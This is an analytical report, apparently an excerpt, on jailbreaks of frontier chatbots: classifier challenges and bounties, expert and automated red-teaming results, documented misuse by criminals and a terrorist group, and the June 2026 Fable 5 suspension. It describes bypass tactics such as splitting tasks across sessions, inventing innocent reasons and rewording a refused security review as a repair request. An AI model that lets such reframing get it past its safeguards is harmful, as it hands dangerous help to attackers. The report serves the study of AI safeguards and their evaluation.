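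Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on days six and seven. One of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline universal jailbreak, which worked on the last question only after the entrant supplied parts of the answer. The other two passed with methods that Anthropic did not consider universal. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had promised.

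The rules made the contest easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on its normal service it could have updated them and investigated suspicious accounts. The contest was harder in another way, because a real attacker needs answers only to the questions their own plan raises and can use a different trick for each.

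The grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* list topics that a good answer should cover and set a minimum number to include. Passing a level therefore meant that the answer was about as detailed as the unguarded model's, but didn't mean that anyone had checked whether it would work.

### The dispute over the contest data

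The February challenge was probably the $30,000 bounty that Pliny stayed out of after a dispute over open data, since the two prizes announced on 5 February total $30,000.

Participants had some reason to complain. The $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour over 3,700 hours, and nearly all participants received nothing. Their failed attempts were still useful to Anthropic, which called the data "invaluable" and planned to use the results to improve its classifiers. With the full records, independent researchers could have looked for near misses and checked how Anthropic decided which jailbreaks were universal.

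The records of the successful attempts contain working methods and detailed answers about chemical weapons. Even a method that failed against Claude might have worked on a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Anthropic published the totals, the winners' names and a general list of the kinds of methods that worked, which is not enough for anyone to check its judgements. Giving the full records to a few independent researchers would have allowed such checks without making the methods public, though it would not have satisfied someone who objects to secrecy itself.

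### Later versions and the meaning of "universal"

Anthropic kept paying outsiders to attack its classifiers as it redesigned them. Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions using eight questions about weapons. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets detailed enough answers to more than five of the questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
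|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Two stages, the first using the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four complete jailbreaks of the oldest version took an average of 27 hours to find, by their finders' own estimates, and the one complete jailbreak of the second version took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and its only high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

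Anthropic's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version depends on a strict definition, under which a jailbreak must get the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues also give a general definition, which requires success on most of the questions. The one high-risk jailbreak arguably meets that definition, because it got answers to at least six of the eight.

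The improvement is also less certain than it appears in the table. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk jailbreaks. If each attempt had the same chance of success, testers would find at most one about 12% of the time even if the final version were no better than the oldest. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series, so the testers did not all face the same task.

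Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreaks for the third version, but expert testers working outside it did. Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore produce no jailbreaks because the people able to find them did not take part.

### Expert tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has such experts. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that its testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time they needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released about six months apart. UK AISI's trends report gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort, presumably from the same comparison.

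That progress was limited to certain subjects. On one model, the testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies pointed out that this is how a new model can look robust in its developer's safety report while people are already posting its toxic replies on social media. Davies attributed the gains to companies' investment in safeguards. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, since differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

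The 2026 results are similar. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but UK AISI could not confirm that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided was misconfigured.

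According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three new models, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful computer-security activity than those on earlier models, though they also inconvenienced harmless users somewhat. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using as much computing as one A100, a common AI chip, would provide in about 80 years. The best jailbreak it found initially got through the safeguards on 10% of a set of computer-security tasks. After further changes, it got through on none.

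UK AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for computer security in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI gave the testers information that a criminal would not get: the exact wording of its rules, the reasoning of the AI system that monitored conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. OpenAI worked to block each method the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

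Anthropic's Fable 5 did better, at least at first. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though UK AISI had made early progress towards one, according to Anti-Abuse in a short initial testing period. Anthropic later reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also tested the safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong".

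A thousand hours of testing without a success is weak evidence on its own that Fable 5's safeguards are strong. In the 2025 challenge, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If Fable 5's safeguards were only as strong as the ones in that challenge, and every hour of testing were equally productive, testers would still have about a three in four chance of finding none in 1,000 hours.

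### One set of attacks on four models

Developers choose their own questions and testers, so their results are hard to compare. FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, tried to solve this by running the same attacks on four models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and built a program that recombined them. They sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and computer attacks. For each model, they estimated how much an attacker with this program would spend to find one method that worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in a subject.

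| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects tested; $24 for computer attacks alone |

Some methods that worked on the weaker models used components that FAR.AI estimates anyone could find with a search engine in about fifteen minutes. The researchers conclude that stronger safeguards are feasible, because every weakness they found has a known defence that another company already uses. They also argue that people who want to do harm will try several chatbots, so overall safety depends on the one with the weakest safeguards. This is true as long as that chatbot is capable enough for the task.

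FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and UK AISI found one in every round, but they tested different kinds of attacker. FAR.AI measured an automated search by a low-effort attacker, while UK AISI measured experts who had inside information and adapted as they learned. UK AISI also tested versions that OpenAI was still fixing. FAR.AI calls its own figures optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker, and its researchers also held some attacks back. For some models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

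### What an hour of testing measures

The six hours UK AISI spent on GPT-5.5 can't be compared directly with the 3,700 hours of the public challenge. Experts succeeded in those six hours, while the 3,700 hours are the combined time of 339 people, who averaged about 11 hours each and almost all failed. The 27-hour average in Anthropic's bounty leaves out everyone who gave up, so it understates how long a typical participant would need.

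The hours experts spend on a jailbreak also build on earlier work. OpenAI notes that many of its outside testers develop their techniques over several launches and already know how its safeguards work. A beginner who spent six hours on GPT-5.5 would probably fail to jailbreak it. The beginners who succeeded in the experiment by Yu and colleagues had to jailbreak only GPT-3.5.

Some jailbreaks also make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods that got past the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who used the second would get many wrong answers and might not notice. This protection is unreliable, however, because OpenAI's best automated jailbreak barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The model solved 83.0% of the security tasks with the jailbreak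 and 83.6% without it when nothing blocked the answers.

Public claims of jailbreaks need the same scrutiny as companies' claims of robustness. Days after Fable 5's launch, Pliny announced a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The first point is plausible, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model, which is easier to jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the claim, but it is also much easier to get past a model's own refusals than to get past its classifiers on the subjects they cover.

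### What outsiders found that companies had missed

Outsiders repeatedly found weaknesses that companies' own tests had missed. Anthropic's automated test suggested that its 2025 classifiers stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, but participants in the challenge found a universal jailbreak within a week. The test used types of attack that Anthropic already knew about, whereas participants could invent new ones. Participants in the earlier bounty had found nothing, perhaps because there were fewer of them, but the bounty also used a stricter prototype and ten questions instead of eight. UK AISI likewise discovered methods that OpenAI's very large automated search had missed.

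OpenAI also gave four private testing organisations access to GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month before launch and fixed everything they found. These cases support testing by outsiders, but not necessarily publishing jailbreak methods. UK AISI and the private teams reported to OpenAI, and Anthropic asked participants in its challenge to follow its disclosure policy. Public posts can still reveal weaknesses that no invited tester was looking for, particularly on subjects that companies do not pay people to test.

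Some independent researchers test models without being invited to. Researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts on Anthropic's models, covering 7,826 harmful requests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that both models resisted most attacks, but that more got through than overall figures would suggest. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least two of three AI judges agreed that it was. In a later version that added Fable 5.1, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), they required agreement from at least four of five judges. Such a change can lower the measured success rate even if the models haven't improved.

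### Amateurs and skilled attackers

Safeguards have improved most against the methods amateurs rely on. In the Italian study, fixed tricks for disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, tried known jailbreaks on three successive Anthropic models and found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension of Fable 5 in June cut the last test short, so the true number for that model is probably higher.

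Someone who copies prompts from a forum is therefore much less likely than in 2023 to get dangerous help from the best-guarded models. Skilled attackers have to work longer, but a delay of six hours or even a week would not stop a determined criminal group or government. The delay would give the company more time to notice the attackers, if it watches for repeated failures and acts on them. An attacker could make those failures harder to notice by spreading them across many accounts.

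Amateurs can also make the task easier by asking about subjects that companies guard less carefully, where the UK testers needed only minutes, or by switching to a weaker chatbot. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that low-skill attacks on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time across the dangerous subjects tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on V4-Pro.

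Automation and publication could also bring skilled methods within amateurs' reach. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. A person with such a tool would need less skill, though probably still money and many attempts. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores how easily an attacker could obtain a method separately from how much skill it takes to use. A method that took a specialist months to find can get the lowest score for ease of discovery while it stays confidential, but it gets the highest once it is public, because attackers no longer have to find it themselves.

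The newest models may have widened the gap between amateurs and experts. OpenAI says internal and external testing showed that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. Astra also refused far more requests than Sol in OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks. But a refusal rate on a fixed set of attacks does not measure how long an expert would need to find a new one, and no outside team seems to have published that time for Astra or for Claude Fable 5.2.

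## What misuse has been observed, and how much jailbreaks add

Criminals, government spies and at least one terrorist group have used closed chatbots to do harm or attempt it. Some got past the safeguards, mostly with stolen accounts, disguised requests or private training. None of the best-documented cases clearly depended on a publicly posted jailbreak.

Much misuse needs no jailbreak. For example, a romance scammer can ask a chatbot to correct the grammar of a love letter, and the request looks the same as an innocent one. Jailbreaks therefore account for only part of the harm people do with chatbots, and published jailbreaks account for a smaller part.

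### What AI companies have caught

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for misuse related to computer attacks between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The figure leaves out anyone whose jailbreak worked without Anthropic noticing.

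OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers mostly add AI to methods they already use. One scam network, apparently in Cambodia, tried to use AI to work faster and make fewer mistakes. Four of the cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are covert influence operations, and most of the others are scams. This work is largely writing and translation, which a chatbot will do for anyone unless something reveals the purpose. Attackers may also use different models at different stages, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so one company may see only part of an operation.

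Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail about individual cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose notable cases, so they are not typical. The table shows six of them.

| Who used Claude | What Claude did for them | How they got the help | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking hacktivist working alone | Helped write attack code and build a site for exposing political opponents | Ran on stolen keys for a month | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
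| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Carried out much of the work of break-ins and data theft | Switched to keys stolen from their victims | Took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider |
| A weapons group in northern Yemen | Wrote guidance software for rockets | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
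| An Iranian malware developer | Built spying software and fake login pages | Broke the work into harmless-looking tasks | Built and tested the tools, but did not use Claude to run live attacks |
| A platform serving virologists | Helped edit research on altering the chikungunya virus | Used resellers and false accounts, and sent some requests to a rival's model | Regained access within days of a ban |
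| A bird-flu researcher | Helped plan experiments and analyse data | Used older models with weaker safeguards | The plan was still at an early stage |

The keys in the first two rows are API keys, passwords that let a program use a model at the account owner's expense. An attacker can use a stolen key to hide their identity and get around a ban, but the key doesn't make the model answer forbidden requests. These attackers may not have needed a jailbreak, because much of what they asked for resembles the work of a hired security tester.

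The Yemeni and Iranian cases come closest to jailbreaking. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian developer's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over later, smaller sessions. The safeguards also blocked many, but not all, of the Yemeni group's requests. People can split up a project without copying anyone's prompt, so keeping jailbreaks off the internet would do little to stop this tactic.

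Anthropic does not link any of the six cases to a publicly shared jailbreak. This is only weak evidence that none was used, because a company has good reason to leave a working method out of a public report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. In FAR.AI's tests, public techniques still worked on some leading models.

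Publicly posted jailbreaks could therefore have helped some attackers without appearing in the threat reports. The companies are best placed to find out. They could compare how often users got forbidden answers before and after a jailbreak appeared online, and search the chats of banned accounts for the posted wording.

Anthropic found only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the operations it described, in which someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another model. It attributes much of the lack of misuse for computer attacks to the models' safeguards. But the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months covered, and attackers who had built their tools around older models had little time to switch.

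### Selling unlocked access

People who can't jailbreak a model can sometimes buy access to one that someone else has unlocked. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia over one such business, which it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four alleged developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

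Microsoft alleges that the group collected customers' login details from public sources, used them to access AI service accounts, altered what the services would do and resold access. The services included Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and the image generator DALL-E, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Buyers received detailed instructions for making forbidden content, including fake intimate images of celebrities. The main victims were the people in these images, who weren't involved in the sales.

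The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. Some suspected members then emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email the lawyers received described a related service with more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, and the sender was accusing others of theft, but it is plausible for a service that customers can use without technical skill.

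Microsoft presents the quarrel as a sign that the lawsuit deterred people. The quarrel shows that the suit alarmed them, but not that they or their customers stopped. Still, it is easier to take legal action against a business like this than against a free prompt that hundreds of people have copied, because the business has sellers to sue and a website to seize.

### Private lessons for Boko Haram

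The most serious reported use of jailbreaks is by Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of its two main factions and published the results in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

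Former members told Juelich that chatbots had helped them build more powerful bombs, identify captured weapons and plan attacks with fewer fighters. Some of this needed no jailbreak. Fighters also asked how to jump a motorcycle over a defensive trench, a question someone could ask for harmless reasons. Juelich told the news agency AFP that explosives were different, because "that's where safeguards should kick in, and they haven't", as quoted in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

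Trainers linked to Islamic State came to the camps and taught selected commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak the models, so the factions did not depend on a prompt from a public forum. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Islamic State also supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions, and the factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. If a model refused a request, the teams could try another model, change accounts or ask the trainers for help.

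One commander said users could get past a refusal by inventing an innocent reason for the request. The beginners in Yu and colleagues' experiment made up similar excuses without training. The trainers may have learned some of their methods from public posts, but a group with trainers, money and six chatbots to choose from could probably have got past refusals without those posts.

The interviews are weaker evidence of how much the chatbots helped. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich spoke to the former members in 2025 and 2026, mostly about events in 2023 and 2024, so the members were describing older models from memory. A fighter who says a bomb became more powerful after advice from a chatbot may be right, but can't easily know what the group's experienced bomb-makers would have achieved without it.

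HSToday notes that the study does not measure the improvement or claim that the attacks would have been impossible without AI. But ASIS International quotes the report as saying that several improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement would have allowed. Both can be true if AI provided some of those improvements but the group could have achieved them more slowly without it.

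The companies told The New York Times that their safeguards had become much better since 2024. Tests by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism give some reason to doubt this, because AI models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. However, the answers to the other 43% would not necessarily have been useful to terrorists.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that AI will probably strengthen existing trends in terrorism, such as attacks by individuals and online propaganda, rather than create entirely new ones. It also predicts that AI will help the authorities who fight terrorism. Juelich's interviews broadly fit the first prediction, since the attacks they describe used conventional weapons. But some of the former members were open to using weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, and better AI help would matter far more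 for those weapons.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Sometimes the person harmed is the user. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI in California Superior Court in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

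The parents allege that ChatGPT advised their son on how to end his life. Their lawyers say they will prove that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The family also argues that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm with the technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

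OpenAI denies responsibility. In its court filing, the company said Raine had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused OpenAI of trying to shift the blame onto the teenager.

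Both sides seem to accept that Raine got past some of the safeguards. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* reports that his parents say so in their lawsuit. They disagree about who is responsible for what followed. OpenAI can argue that the 100 warnings prove its safeguards detected the danger and responded. The family can reply that a system with so many signs of danger should have stopped the conversation. A teenager in distress will also predictably hide the reason for a question, and a rule against doing so is unlikely to protect him.

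Neither side's reported account involves a jailbreak copied from the internet. Raine seems to have found his own way past the safeguards, as most people who push back against a refusal probably do. Stopping enthusiasts from publishing prompts would not have helped him, but better recognition of a user in danger might have.

The parents have asked for a jury trial, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. Other families have brought similar cases. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general filed separate suits against the company on 14 October, accusing it of a wider range of illegal conduct.

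### Estimating what publication adds

These cases show that people misuse chatbots, but not how much harm one more published jailbreak would do. A rough estimate multiplies five factors:

added harm = people who use the method × share with harmful aims × chance of a correct, usable answer × chance they could not have got it otherwise × size of the harm

The first factor should count only people who use the method because somebody published it, not those who would have found it themselves. The last factor is an average over everyone who gets such an answer, including those who never act on it.

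That average can be far below the worst case. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to building a weapon. An attacker also needs materials and an organisation, and a terrorist group that depends on local people for recruits and money may lose that support if it kills indiscriminately.

Suppose 100,000 people use a newly published universal jailbreak. Some want a scam email, and a few want expert help attacking essential services. The numbers in the table are invented.

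| Factor | Scam email | Expert help with a major attack |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the method | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with this aim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of a correct, usable answer | 90% | 10% |
| Chance they could not have got it otherwise | 1% | 20% |
| Average harm per answer | $500 | $10 million |
| Expected added harm | $4,500 | $2 million |

The $10 million comes from assuming that one in a hundred people who get the expert help goes on to cause $1 billion of damage. The expected harm from the major attack is over 400 times that from the scam emails because the attack does so much more damage, even though only ten people want to carry one out and 1,000 want a scam email.

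For a dangerous subject, the result then depends heavily on whether people could have got the help elsewhere. The next table shows the expert case with one factor changed at a time.

| Change | Expected added harm |
|---|---|
| None | $2 million |
| An open-weight model gives nearly everyone the same help, so the fourth factor falls to 0.1% | $10,000 |
| Nobody could get the help anywhere else | $10 million |
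| The company blocks the method after 1,000 people have used it | $20,000 |
| The answers are usable half as often | $1 million |

The same jailbreak can therefore be almost harmless or very dangerous, depending on what other models can do at the time. A fast fix also helps a great deal, but only if the people with the worst aims are not among the first to use the jailbreak, and those of them who follow jailbreak forums closely may well be.

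In this example, the $2 million average comes from about a 1 in 500 chance of a billion-dollar disaster, and otherwise no harm from such an attack. Someone who publishes the method will almost certainly see nothing bad happen and may conclude that publishing it was safe. But if 100 people each published a method with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%. The absence of a known catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence that publishing jailbreaks for very capable models is safe.

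Multiplying averages can also overstate the harm. Suppose half of would-be attackers are experts. They have an 80% chance of getting a usable answer, because they can spot and correct mistakes, but only a 5% chance of being unable to get it elsewhere. For the other half, who are novices, the two figures are reversed. Multiplying the two chances gives 4% for each group. Across everyone, both chances average 42.5%, and multiplying those averages gives 18%, more than four times the correct figure. An estimate should work out the harm for each group separately and then add the results.

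The formula also leaves out people like Adam Raine, who had no wish to harm anyone else. An estimate for jailbreaks that unlock self-harm advice would have to use the share of users who are vulnerable instead of the share who have harmful aims.

### Whether people could have got the help elsewhere

Researchers use the word "uplift" for the help a person gets from a model beyond what they could have got without it. The uplift from a jailbreak is narrower because it excludes anything the person could have got by asking the same chatbot plainly, trying one with weaker safeguards or downloading an open-weight model. A study that compared chatbot users with people who had only a search engine would overstate what a jailbreak adds if those other routes also worked.

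For some harmful subjects, people can often get a chatbot's help without a jailbreak. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 with 110 requests about surveillance, such as tracking individuals or planning hidden monitoring systems. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of 55 jailbreak prompts (73%).

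The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The two sets also described different tasks, so comparing them does not measure the effect of adding a jailbreak to the same request. If anything, the test favoured the jailbreaks, because it used approaches that had worked in a pilot. In that pilot, ChatGPT often refused prompts containing well-known jailbreak phrases. Some of the requests could have come from an engineer with an ordinary job, which may explain why ChatGPT answered so many. The result supports a low fourth factor for surveillance, but it provides little evidence about subjects that companies guard more heavily.

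Anthropic judges how much AI helps computer attackers by how far it increases their speed, scale and depth. It says that the lone hacktivist and others ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is believable because its investigators saw the work, but they did not compare these attackers with similar ones who lacked Claude. Several of the attackers also used attack software that anyone can download. Someone could connect such software to an open-weight model, though the results would be weaker if that model were less capable.

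The evidence from biology is mixed. The platform for virologists used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, so a Claude jailbreak would have given its customers only whatever Claude could do better than those models. Another customer of a reseller got Claude Opus 5, without a jailbreak, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the proposal was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

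The bird-flu researcher is the clearest example of safeguards limiting the help someone could get from a chatbot. The plan involved changes that could help the virus spread between mammals, though Anthropic does not claim that this person intended harm. The company's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these older models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

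Anthropic's tests of its 2025 models, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, indicated that they could not meaningfully assist a skilled user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for current models. A published jailbreak for a current model could have given this researcher much more help than Sonnet 4 did, though it would have added little if a rival's model was equally capable and less well guarded.

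## A case in detail: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government issued an order that led the company to switch the model off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past one of the model's safeguards, and Amazon had told officials. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days later.

Professionals found this jailbreak and reported it to officials instead of posting it publicly. The case therefore shows what reporting a jailbreak to officials can lead to, and public posting may have quite different effects. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that a second researcher's public announcement of a Fable 5 jailbreak also worried officials, but they cited Amazon's report when they explained the order to reporters.

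### From release to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Anthropic had turned down contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Around the start of June, the White House also threatened export controls, which are legal limits on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. According to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), the White House had learned that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had ended its access without needing a threat.

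On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had made it clear to Anthropic that its next release would be the first test of the order.

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the plan several times and nobody had objected.

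On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. The warning was unexpected from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon declined to discuss the calls. Nolan could not establish whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests or Amazon had run them on its own initiative.

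On Friday 12 June, at 1 p.m. Washington time, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" but, according to the company's side, gave no details. Anthropic kept the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received an order barring every foreign national from using them, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison had written a short program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the program stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

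The order mentioned only foreigners, but the government wanted the models offline altogether. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, realised that the order would do this and called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

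### What the researchers got Fable 5 to do

The most detailed public description of the finding comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. When she published her assessment, she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

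Moussouris explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when the researchers asked for repairs instead. In several further manual steps, they turned its output into scripts to test whether the repairs worked.

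A script that tests a repair often has to trigger the original flaw to check that it no longer causes a problem. The same script, run on an unrepaired program, would show that the flaw is real and how to trigger it. This may be why the accounts of the report differ. Moussouris describes test scripts, while Anthropic later said that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its first statement, on the night of the order, Anthropic had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, known flaws.

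Moussouris concluded that the researchers had not bypassed anything, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Her argument is persuasive as a case that the work was not harmful, but less convincing as a case that it was not a jailbreak. Fable 5 had refused to look for security problems, then did much of the same work when the request was worded differently. That fits the usual meaning of a jailbreak, and Anthropic counted it as a minor one. In the company's view, the researchers had only got through to the safety margin, which consists of requests that are probably harmless but that it blocks on purpose.

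### Five accounts of its severity

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It went to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on 14 June, according to SC Media. Nearly 150 security specialists had signed it by 16 June (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). CNAS published an analysis on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline.

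| Account | How serious the finding was | Evidence behind the account |
|---|---|---|
| The administration | It opened the way to Mythos's abilities in computer attacks | Amazon's report and, later, the government's own tests |
| Anthropic | It gave routine defensive help that weaker models also give | A demonstration, a report it believed to be Amazon's, and its own tests |
| Moussouris | It was defensive work that every capable model should do | The report, which Anthropic gave her |
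| The open letter | It enabled code review, which is not an offensive ability | The signers' experience with AI models |
| CNAS | Its exact severity was unresolved | Statements from both sides |

The 150 signatures are weaker evidence about the finding than they look. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report. Their letter is better evidence about what other models can do, since many signers work with them. The signers called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and said GPT-5.5, two Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had the same ability.

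Anthropic tested this claim by giving other models the tasks from the report. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in the result, but anyone with the report could repeat the test, and Amazon helped Anthropic review the evidence.

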